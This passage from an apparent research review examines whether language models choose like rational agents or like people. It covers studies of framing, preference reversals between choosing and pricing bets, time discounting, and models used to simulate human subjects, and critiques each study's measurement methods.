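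Two tasks closer to finance gave similar results. When models forecast a random series from its past values, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash expected movements to persist for too long, as people do, while the larger models came close to the true persistence. When models decided how much to invest after seeing a chart of a stock's price, the larger models' investments depended more on visually striking parts of the chart, which made them more like people's.

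Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the errors. The rational-investor prompt modestly improved answers to both the preference and the belief questions. It also changed how confident the models said they were and whether they described their reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Prompts that combined this role with further useful information did not reduce the errors, so the role's benefit seems fragile.

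Telling a model that an answer reflects a bias may not reduce the bias either. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B research papers that describe loss aversion as a bias, and the models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported more of it in people. However, they also told the models to use only the information provided, so the models may have treated the paper as a description of how to answer.

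### Gains and losses in a story

Payne wrote new scenarios so that the models could not recall the classic problems. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on and off. Each scenario had two versions, one describing an opportunity and the other a threat. The models answered each version 25 times, choosing between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option. In the sports scenario, for example, the safe option gained half a point for sure, and the riskiest had a 25% chance of gaining two points. In the threat version, the options had the same numbers but prevented the opponent from gaining points.

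The table shows how often the five models together chose the safe option. Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the last column.

| Scenario | Opportunity | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sports championship | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% |
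| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The effect was largest in the sports scenario, nearly absent in the merger scenario and reversed in the career scenario, where all five models became more cautious under threat. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation without a story, the effect disappeared. Payne concludes that the effect comes from the language of the scenarios, which carries human attitudes to risk into the models.

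The sports scenario is weaker evidence for this than the size of its effect suggests, because its two versions describe different situations. The game is tied with two minutes left in the opportunity version, while the team is 15 points behind in the threat version. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in a close game and take risks when far behind, and expected utility theory permits this because the final scores differ. The mathematical version removed the state of the game along with the rest of the story, so it can't show whether the state of the game or the rest of the story caused the effect.

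Every option in a scenario also had the same expected value. A model that calculates expected value therefore finds a tie, and even a slight influence from the story can decide the answer. This would explain why Payne found little relation between how often a model calculated expected values and how strongly the framing affected it. An experimenter could measure the strength of the effect by raising the safe option from 0.5 points to 0.6, 0.7 and so on until the model stops gambling.

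### A score that rewards the human pattern

Ge and colleagues tested framing by turning each possible gain into a loss of the same size. If p(gain) is how often a model picks a given lottery in the gain version, and p(loss) is how often it picks the same lottery in the loss version, the frame-consistency score is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A score of one means that the model's choices reverse exactly when gains become losses. *Economicus*, the risk-neutral benchmark, scores one. It prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $3,500, but prefers a sure loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000. By this measure, the commercial reasoning models were barely sensitive to the switch from gains to losses, while the conversational models were highly sensitive. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people were much closer to the reasoning models.

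The formula may explain much of the surprising result. Someone who follows prospect theory typically takes the sure $3,500 when it is a gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss. These choices also reverse exactly, so they score one, as does a group that splits evenly in both versions. But an expected-utility maximizer who is risk-averse enough takes the sure option both times and scores zero on this pair.

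Unlike the disease problem, this test changes the final outcomes between versions, so a consistent agent can choose differently in each. The score therefore measures whether choices for losses mirror those for gains, not whether an agent violates expected utility. The conversational models' low scores could come from caution in both versions or from always answering "A", which also scores zero.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

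The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another inconsistency in 1971. A common example, which *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits to Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, uses two bets:

- the safer bet has an 8/9 chance of $4;
- the riskier bet has a 1/9 chance of $40.

People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists call this a preference reversal.

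An 8/9 chance of $4 has an expected value of about $3.56, and a 1/9 chance of $40 has an expected value of about $4.44. A consistent expected-value maximizer prices the bets at these amounts and chooses the riskier one, so it can't choose one bet and price the other higher.

An expected-utility maximizer that wants more money and states its certainty equivalents as prices cannot choose one bet and price the other higher, because the bet with the higher expected utility always has the higher certainty equivalent. For example, with utility √x and no other wealth, the certainty equivalents are about $3.16 for the safer bet and $0.49 for the riskier one, so the agent chooses the safer bet and also prices it higher.

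A reversal can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5, and will buy or sell at these prices. It buys the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and sells that for $3. It has lost $2 and has no bet left.

One explanation is that choosing and pricing draw attention to different features of a lottery. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), experiments from 1990 showed that people give payoffs more weight when they state a price than when they choose. A price is an amount of money, so the $40 payoff stands out when people set one, while the 8/9 chance of winning may stand out more when they choose.

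### Reversals from stable preferences

Noise can produce the same lopsided pattern without any change in preference. Suppose an agent prefers the safer bet, chooses it in 90% of trials, and prices it higher in only 60% because pricing is harder. If the errors are independent, it will choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of trials, and do the opposite in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

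In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the human evidence noise could explain. They analysed 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more risk-averse when choosing than when stating valuations. Yet 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences once the analysis allowed for noise and differences between people.

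A stricter test by O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a different result. They matched each person's choices to that person's own valuations and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But people were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in only about half of the groups, and the difference had no consistent direction when they compared two gambles with two outcomes each. The rejections could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

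The difficulty of pricing a lottery can bias answers as well as make them noisy. Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that people who find a lottery hard to compare with sums of money price it too close to the middle of the range on offer. An 8/9 chance of $4 is almost a sure $4, so it is easy to price. A 1/9 chance of $40 is harder to compare with a sure sum, so a range from $0 to $40 would pull its price towards $20, but the bias would not affect a direct choice between the two lotteries.

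Shubatt and Yang tested this by having people value lotteries as chances of winning a prize instead of as sums of money. As they had predicted, the reversals disappeared in the aggregate. Still, noise and difficulty may not fully explain the reversals. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* found people quite regular within choice tasks and within valuation tasks, but concluded that the two kinds of task seem to evoke very different cognitive processes.

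### A direct test on language models

The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a preregistered experiment that tested for these reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, some with nearly equal expected values and some in which one bet had a modest advantage. For each pair, each model chose between the bets and stated a selling price for each one, in three separate prompts. Each prompt ran ten times at the model's lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest.

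If c is the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v is the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, the inconsistency rate is

c·(1 − v) + (1 − c)·v.

The first part is the classic human reversal and the second part is its opposite. Equal prices count half towards v.

| Reasoning setting | Classic reversal | Opposite reversal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
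| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

The total fell in all four models when they reasoned more, with the largest drop for Claude and the smallest for GPT-5.5. It was low in the dominance checks, so the models were not simply failing to compare bets.

The totals are hard to interpret, because an agent that chose and priced at random would score 50%. The lopsidedness is more informative. The post also calculates the smallest disagreement compatible with the observed values of c and v, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. It concludes that independent sampling noise can't explain the result, but such noise can still explain it if pricing is noisier than choosing. For example, the agent above, with c = 0.9 and v = 0.6, has a stable preference but a minimum disagreement of 30%.

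Ties could explain much of the rest, as they might for the urns. Suppose two bets have the same expected value, and a model prices both at that value but always chooses the safer one. Then c = 1 and v = 0.5, so its inconsistency rate is 50%, all in the classic direction, even though its choices don't contradict its prices. If a model did this on 60% of the pairs and was perfectly consistent on the others, its inconsistency rate would be 30%, close to the average at the highest setting.

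As in the Allais problem, repeating the same pair many times helps rule out noise. If a model has a stable preference and its errors are equally likely to go either way, c and v should both be above one half or both below it. A pair where the model usually chooses the safer bet but usually prices the riskier one strictly higher would be much better evidence of a real reversal than a high average rate.

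### Prices for things without risk

Models also give conflicting valuations when no gamble is involved. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item and how much one offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. If a model says the user would pay at most $500 for one room and $420 for another, and both cost the same, it should also say the first room's price would have to rise by $80 for the answers to be consistent.

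Depending on the model, the answers to the two questions differed by more than chance in 20 to 42 of 48 comparisons (41.7% to 87.5%) and clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six (2.1% to 12.5%). Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest average error for hotels, about $247, but the fewest detectable differences, perhaps because its answers varied too much for the test to detect many of them. The results show that part of a gap between two valuations can arise without any attitude to risk. But both questions asked for sums of money, so they don't compare choosing with pricing.

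A third way to get a price is to infer it from choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, then estimated how much each model would pay for each feature. The estimates for larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro were mostly higher than those for human guests, and fell when the prompt described the user as a student on a budget. Reusens and colleagues excluded several smaller models because they always chose the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices. Asking the remaining models to price the same features directly would show whether their stated prices match their choices.

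### What a sharper test would need

For gambles, the most useful change would be to rule out tie-breaking, as a bonus on the unknown urn would. This could be done by making the riskier bet's expected value 10%, 20% or 30% higher than the safer one's. A model with a genuine reversal would still choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher. Models would also be less likely to rely on recall if the gambles were unfamiliar and had three or four outcomes.

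The experimenter could also follow Shubatt and Yang and ask the model for a probability instead of a price: what chance of $50 is as good as each bet? An expected-value maximizer would answer about 7.1% for the 8/9 chance of $4 and 8.9% for the 1/9 chance of $40. If a model's reversals disappear with this question, they probably come from the difficulty of pricing bets in money.

Finally, the experimenter can test each stated price with a choice. If a model prices the riskier bet at $5, the next prompt offers it either that bet or a sure $4.50. A model that takes the $4.50 has contradicted its own price. Since this choice doesn't involve the safer bet, the error would be in the pricing rather than in the comparison of the two bets.

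## Choosing between money now and money later

The four axioms of expected utility theory concern uncertain outcomes and don't restrict how much an agent cares about when an outcome arrives. An agent can satisfy all four and value $100 next year at $95, $50 or $5 today. Economists describe these preferences with a discount function, which specifies how much less a payment is worth the later it arrives. Language models discount the future much more steeply than people in some experiments and much less steeply in others. The length of the delay seems to have little effect on several models' choices.

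### Two discount functions

For an exponential discounter, a payment loses the same percentage of its value with every month of delay. If a share δ of the value survives each month, a payment x that arrives after d months is worth

V = x·δ^d.

A hyperbolic discounter values the same payment at

V = x / (1 + k·d),

where a higher k means steeper discounting.

Suppose k is 0.1 a month. The agent takes $100 now over $130 in 6 months, because the $130 is worth only 130/1.6 ≈ $81 to it. If both payments are delayed by 24 months, the $100 is worth 100/3.4 ≈ $29.4 and the $130 is worth 130/4 = $32.5, so the agent plans to wait for the $130. But once the 24 months have passed, it faces the original choice and takes the $100. It changes its mind ten months before the $100 is due, when it values both payments at $50.

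| Payment | Value with k = 0.1 (hyperbolic) | Value with δ = 0.95 (exponential) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 now | $100 | $100 |
| $130 in 6 months | $81.3 | $95.6 |
| $100 in 24 months | $29.4 | $29.2 |
| $130 in 30 months | $32.5 | $27.9 |

The exponential discounter prefers the $100 in both cases. An extra six-month wait always multiplies a payment's value by δ^6, whether it starts today or in two years. For the hyperbolic discounter, the same wait multiplies the value by 1/1.6 ≈ 0.63 if it starts today and by 3.4/4 = 0.85 if it starts in two years. Among rules that depend only on the delay, the exponential is the only one for which the starting date never matters and plans always stay consistent.

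A hyperbolic discounter can lose money by changing its mind, much like the agent in the money pump argument. Suppose it is due to receive $100 in 24 months. It will pay $1 today to swap this for $130 in 30 months, which it currently values about $3 more. Two years later, it will pay $10 to swap back and get the $100 immediately. It ends up with the original $100, minus the $11 it paid for the swaps. It loses money because its rankings on the two dates conflicted, though each was consistent on its own.

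### An early finding of steep discounting

In *LLM economicus?*, Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo had nine models choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They used 217 combinations of sum and delay and asked about each one 100 times. They took the immediate sum at which a model's choices split evenly as its present value for the $1,000.

Six of the nine models failed a basic check. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B did not consistently value later payments less. Ross and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic function only to the other three, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study. The function fitted the two GPT models closely (R² of 0.99 and 0.97) but not Gemini (0.57), so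 Gemini's estimated discount rate, k, is a poor summary of its choices.

One of the questions printed by Ross and colleagues offers $1,000 in a month or $920 now. A model that takes the $920 turns down a return of 8.7% in a month, which compounds to about 170% a year. They acknowledge that there is no agreed rational discount rate, because it depends on interest rates and other economic conditions, but they call the models' discounting much more irrational than rational. That seems fair for returns this high. The models are several generations old, though, so the result may not apply to current ones.

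### Whether a hyperbolic curve implies patience

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a later payment of $500 to $30,000, delayed by 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later payment at which a model would be indifferent between the two. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 24 months, its discount curve has a value of 0.5 at 24 months. Unlike the lottery test in the same paper, this method uses dollar amounts rather than fitted utilities.

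The main analysis excluded models without a consistent discount curve. A hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, while an exponential function fitted it poorly. Across the remaining models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability and the exponential fit got worse. Larger models give less noisy answers, but that alone should not make the exponential fit worse, so the shape of the curves probably changes with capability.

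Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because hyperbolic discounting gives long-term outcomes more weight than exponential discounting does. That comparison holds for two curves that agree at some earlier date. If a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter both value a payment in 12 months at half its amount, the hyperbolic discounter values a payment in five years at 17% of its amount and the exponential one values it at 3%. For a payment in ten years, the figures are 9% and 0.1%.

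But the comparison can go the other way if the two agents have different rates. An exponential discounter who takes off 1% a month values a payment in five years at 55% of its amount. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 values it at only 14%, and gives less weight than the exponential one to every payment in roughly the next 30 years. With k = 0.01, a hyperbolic discounter would value the five-year payment at 63% of its amount, and with k = 0.4, at 4%. How much weight GPT-4o gives the future therefore depends on the fitted k and on how far ahead one looks, and can't be read from the shape of its curve alone. The experiment covered only five years.

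Simple arithmetic could also produce a hyperbolic curve. Suppose a model calculates the later payment needed to match $1,000 now by adding 2% of the $1,000 for each month of waiting, as with simple interest. For a delay of 60 months, it adds 120% and gets $2,200, the same amount a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.02 would require. An exponential discounter would compound the 2% and require about $3,281. Multiplying is easier than compounding, especially for a model that has to answer with a single letter.

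This explanation matters because a model that calculates simple interest on the gap between two payments doesn't change its plans. It makes the same choice between $100 and $130 whether the six-month gap starts today or in two years. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the smaller sum immediately, and so did Ross and colleagues, so neither experiment can distinguish such a model from a true hyperbolic discounter. To test whether GPT-4o's plans are inconsistent, an experimenter would have to delay both payments.

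### Models that don't respond to delay as expected

Tak and colleagues asked small open models to choose between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They summarized the choices with

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·r)),

where d is the number of days between the payments and r is the premium for waiting, such as 0.25 for $25 instead of $20. A longer delay should make waiting less attractive, so b₁ should be negative, and a larger premium should make it more attractive, so b₂ should be positive. The premium at which a model is evenly split should therefore rise with the delay. For a hyperbolic discounter choosing between money today and money later, this premium is simply k·d, so the formula suits such an agent well.

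Most of the models did not require a larger premium to accept a longer delay. The fit for Qwen3-4B with thinking on implied that it required a smaller one. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays with thinking on or off, although the premiums differed in size between the two modes.

Thinking brought Qwen3-4B very close to expected-value maximization in the risk task but helped less here. A plausible reason is that a lottery with stated odds contains everything needed to calculate its expected value, whereas calculating an answer to a question about delayed money requires the model to supply its own interest rate.

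The offers may also have made the estimates less reliable. One group of questions included offers as low as $55 later instead of $54 today, a return of about 3.8% a year even over the longest delay of 180 days. In the other group, the smallest premium was 17%, for waiting at most six weeks to get $7 instead of $6. An agent with ordinary savings should almost always wait. If a model does so, a few mistakes can determine the estimated effect of delay. This wouldn't explain the result for a model that often takes the earlier payment.

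Tak and colleagues included questions in which both payments come later. A model might choose between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, and separately between $20 in four weeks and $25 in six. A hyperbolic discounter should be more willing to wait for the $25 in the second case. But the formula uses only the gap between the payments, so it does not distinguish between the two questions. Comparing the answers to the two questions would directly test for inconsistent planning.

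### Asking a model to think ahead

A discount rate is easier to interpret if it changes sensibly with the instructions. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to name the first question at which it would wait four weeks.

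The experiment compared each model's answers when prompted to be future-oriented with its answers when prompted to be present-oriented. The effect was measured as the difference between the average discount factors in the two conditions, where the discount factor is the value of the later payment as a share of its amount. The largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it.

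GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented, which is the wrong direction. Its answers to the same question varied widely, as did those of Llama 3.1 8B, so this result may be partly chance. Grok-3 and the Gemma model had the opposite problem of giving the same answer in every trial.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. None of the 12 models changed its answers systematically when told that it was a person living in Iran, the USA or Europe. Ignoring the country may be reasonable, because knowing where a person lives doesn't help much in predicting how patient they are, though Mazyaki and colleagues regard it as a failure to personalize.

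It is useful for an assistant to be able to adopt a user's attitude to time, but following an instruction to be patient isn't evidence that the model is itself patient. The list is also too coarse to measure ordinary patience. A model that prefers 19 cents in one week to 20 cents in four turns down a return of 5.3% in three weeks, which compounds to about 144% a year. Anyone who compares the offers with a normal interest rate therefore switches at the second question. Switching later indicates extreme impatience, or perhaps the view that a few cents aren't worth waiting for.

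### Locating the preference inside one model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a small model that determine its choices between short-term and long-term options. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that has no thinking mode. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates its internal activations.

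The researchers used activation patching, among other methods. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. This method, a faster approximation of it, and linear probes all pointed to layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect in layer 24. The activations for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the end of the user's message but were clearly separated by the start of the model's reply.

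Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a pattern associated with long-term choices to the activations. At layer 22, this raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 77%. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. The choice therefore depends on activations that researchers can find and change. But the same layers carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so the researchers have not found a part of the model that deals only with patience.

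Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested behaviour with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The model's estimated discount rate, k, was below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the model and about 77 days for people. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the 4B model became more biased towards the present and an 8B model became more patient.

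This is the opposite of what Ross and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models and used different human benchmarks. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and the questionnaire uses sums of less than $100, while the earlier study used $1,000. The same model could therefore seem patient compared with one human benchmark and impatient compared with the other.

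Another explanation is that the newer model partly ignores the dates. A model that always picked the larger number would have a k of zero and look perfectly patient. To test whether models take dates into account, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and at least $100,000 in 10 years. Some prompts also set a deadline for the money to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the 10-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases, and its choice depended mostly on where the option appeared in the prompt.

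With no deadline, the model's choices were stable when the options swapped places, so position bias alone doesn't explain its apparent patience. But that patience may have little to do with weighing the wait. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the option that could meet the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed with more distant deadlines. Estimates of k should be more meaningful for models that pass a deadline check like this one.

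### What a discount rate could mean for a system without money

People may prefer money now because they are impatient, doubt that the later payment will arrive, or want to invest the money in the meantime. None of these reasons obviously applies to a language model, which receives neither payment and finishes its answer long before either is due.

Even for people, choices about money are an imperfect measure of patience. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should choose $130 in six months over $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100 today, repay about $102.50 when the $130 arrives, and keep the remaining $27.50. A good financial adviser would therefore compare the return from waiting with the interest rates available to the client, and a model trained on financial advice might do the same.

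The steep discounting in *LLM economicus?* doesn't fit competent advice of this kind, because the models gave up returns far above any normal interest rate. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve doesn't fit it either, because compound interest leads to exponential discounting. The models may have learned the principle that money now is worth more than money later without learning a sensible rate to apply. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked Gemini why it had switched at the sixth question, it cited the time value of money and called a 33% return over three weeks a "reasonable benchmark".

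A model may also be predicting what a typical person would choose. In tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek's model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its answer on "a model of common human decision-making". It named the seventh question once and the fifth another time, and wrote that either was plausible for a person. Qwen3 gave a similar account. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the answers, but imitation would also explain why some models discount hyperbolically, as people tend to, and why they become less patient when the prompt describes a disaster.

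Changing the interest rate in the prompt would help show whether a model is giving financial advice or imitating people's choices. Suppose someone must choose between $1,000 now and $1,100 in a year, and could use the money to pay off a credit card that charges 25%. A model that gives sound financial advice should recommend the $1,000. If the person instead has no debts and a savings account that pays 3%, it should recommend waiting. A model that only reproduces how long people typically wait would be less likely to change its answer.

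Neither result would show whether the model itself cares when things happen. Choices about outcomes that nobody can invest or borrow against, such as preventing one illness this year or two similar illnesses in ten years, are more informative about that. They also avoid a problem caused by the curvature of utility. An agent with square-root utility that values next year's utility at 90% of today's needs about $123 next year to give up $100 now, because 0.9 × √123 ≈ √100. An analyst who looks only at the dollar amounts would conclude that the agent values next year's utility at 81% of today's. Training a model to be more risk-averse about money could therefore make it look less patient even if its attitude to time stayed the same.

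## Models as stand-ins for human subjects

Some researchers want a language model that predicts how people choose, so they can test an experiment or a policy on simulated people first. This aim partly conflicts with rational choice. In the Allais problem, for example, a good stand-in must switch from the safer option to the larger prize between its two choices about as often as people do, even though switching violates the independence axiom. A model that always maximizes expected value would predict that nobody takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000.

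### Predicting other people's choices

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which of two gambles a person would choose. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a dataset in which at least 15 people answered each one.

When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions followed expected value much more closely than people's choices did. Judging from the reported errors, GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while most people chose that gamble in about 74%. Without reasoning, the predictions were noisy. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to weight the probabilities correctly in some answers and ignore them completely in others. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer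 to what people actually chose.

Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn from edited text, which contains fewer mistakes than ordinary behaviour. People also expect others to be rational. In a second task, people and models judged how strongly various choices showed that someone wanted a particular item. Choosing one candy over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the ranking implied by rational choice. A model that predicts behaviour badly may therefore still seem human to the people who judge it.

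All five models date from 2024. Ge and colleagues found that newer reasoning models stay close to expected value in their own choices, but when predicting people's choices, such a model could calculate both expected values and then allow for the human attraction to sure sums. Researchers could test this by giving a current reasoning model the same problems and asking what share of people would choose each gamble.

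### Giving the model a persona

A researcher can also tell the model whom to imitate. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used 400 invented personas, half of them men and half women, with 100 for each decade of age from 20 to 60. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, had written the personas as short biographies that mention jobs, hobbies and politics. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B then did three tasks for each persona:

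- classify the person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse;
- split $10 between a stock fund and government bonds on the person's behalf;
- compare gambles with sure sums as that person, which gave certainty equivalents for a prospect-theory fit.

| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
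| Dollars in stocks | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| α for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| λ | 0.516 | 0.491 | 1.028 | 1.038 |

Gender had a very large effect on the labels, a moderate effect on the investments and almost none on the fitted parameters. Age followed a similar pattern. Llama classified 54% of people in their twenties as risk-averse and 72% of those in their fifties, but Liu, Yang and Tam found no significant differences in the parameters. They suggest that the models can't take a persona into account in a complex decision.

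The measurement may partly explain this result. One gamble offered a 30% chance of $200 and otherwise paid $100, and the sure sums fell from $200 to $100 in steps of about 11%. A risk-neutral agent values this gamble at $130, and an agent with square-root utility values it at about $126.40. Both accept a sure $141.42 and refuse the next sum down, $125.99, so their answers can't distinguish them.

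The printed formula for the fit also omits the step that converts a gamble's value back into dollars. With α = 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth about $129, but the formula gives 72. If the fitting program compared the unconverted value with the dollar answers, α had to stay close to 1 for every persona. Certainty equivalents of $112 and $159 for this gamble reflect very different attitudes to risk, but they would then give α values of 0.97 and 1.04.

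Liu, Yang and Tam then trained both models to follow personas more closely. They used direct preference optimization, a method that makes one of two texts more likely and the other less likely. The preferred text was a statement about risk that matched the persona's label from the first task, and the other contradicted that label.

The trained models were tested on new personas, such as a venture capitalist who pursues large gains but is very cautious about losses. All the parameters moved in the intended direction, but those for losses moved most. Llama's λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for personas who seek risk in both gains and losses, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for those who avoid it in both. Its α changed by less than 0.01 for every type of persona. Average scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, hardly changed.

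The training labels came from the models' own answers, not from human choices. The result therefore shows that training can make a model's valuations match its answers about a persona more closely, but not that those answers are accurate. Even after training, Llama's λ was below 1 for all four types, while estimates for people are usually around 2.

### Training on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's responses in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The experiments included choices13k and choices between earlier and later payments. The researchers kept the original model fixed and trained new parameters equal to 0.15% of its size.

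Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, so it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response a person made. The figure was about 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialized psychological models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

Centaur was compared with prospect theory on gambles and with hyperbolic discounting on delayed payments. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each of these models used a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's prompt could include a participant's earlier choices. If someone has taken the safe option ten times in a row, Centaur can predict an eleventh, while a prospect-theory model with fixed parameters makes the same prediction for everyone facing the same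 gamble. Part of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from recognizing individual habits rather than from a better account of risk.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* supports this explanation. In its experiments, Centaur still beat the specialized models when the prompt contained no task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the prompt left out earlier choices. Neuroscience News describes another test, in which researchers replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose one particular option. Centaur kept giving the answers recorded in the original data.

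Ignoring a strange instruction is a serious weakness in a stand-in for human subjects, because a new experiment often differs from an old one only in its instructions. This behavior is unsurprising in a model trained only to predict recorded responses, and it doesn't make those predictions less accurate.

A simulated participant also has no earlier human choices to copy, so Binz and colleagues had Centaur continue from its own responses. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and the spread of scores was almost identical.

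*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) is less positive about Centaur. In some runs of a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur never adapted. In a card-sorting task, it kept applying outdated rules much more than people do. The paper also reports that Centaur had difficulty reproducing the effect that the slot-machine task was designed to measure, so a model can match people's average score without using their strategy. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, which its developers regard as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

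None of these simulations involved lotteries with stated odds. The main tests of unfamiliar settings by Binz and colleagues did not either. They used a learning task with a new story, a choice among three options with unknown payoffs, and logic problems. It is therefore still unclear how well Centaur would simulate choices between new lotteries.

### Training on arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model that had never seen human text. It had about 10 million parameters and learned from a million equations of the kind used to calculate expected values and discounted payments, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version of the training data, numbers appeared as often as they do in ordinary life, with many probabilities near 0 or 1 and many small sums. In another, all numbers within a range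 were equally likely.

The researchers gave this network the calculation for each option, recorded the resulting internal activations, and fitted a regression that predicts human choice rates from them. The network itself makes no choices, and the human data enter only through the regression. The table shows how much of the variation in choice rates each method explained on data left out of the fit. The gambles come from choices13k, which has 15,153 participants, and the delayed payments come from a study with 12,906.

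| Basis for the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, everyday numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Everyday numbers, with answers removed and signs scrambled | 38.5% | 68.3% |
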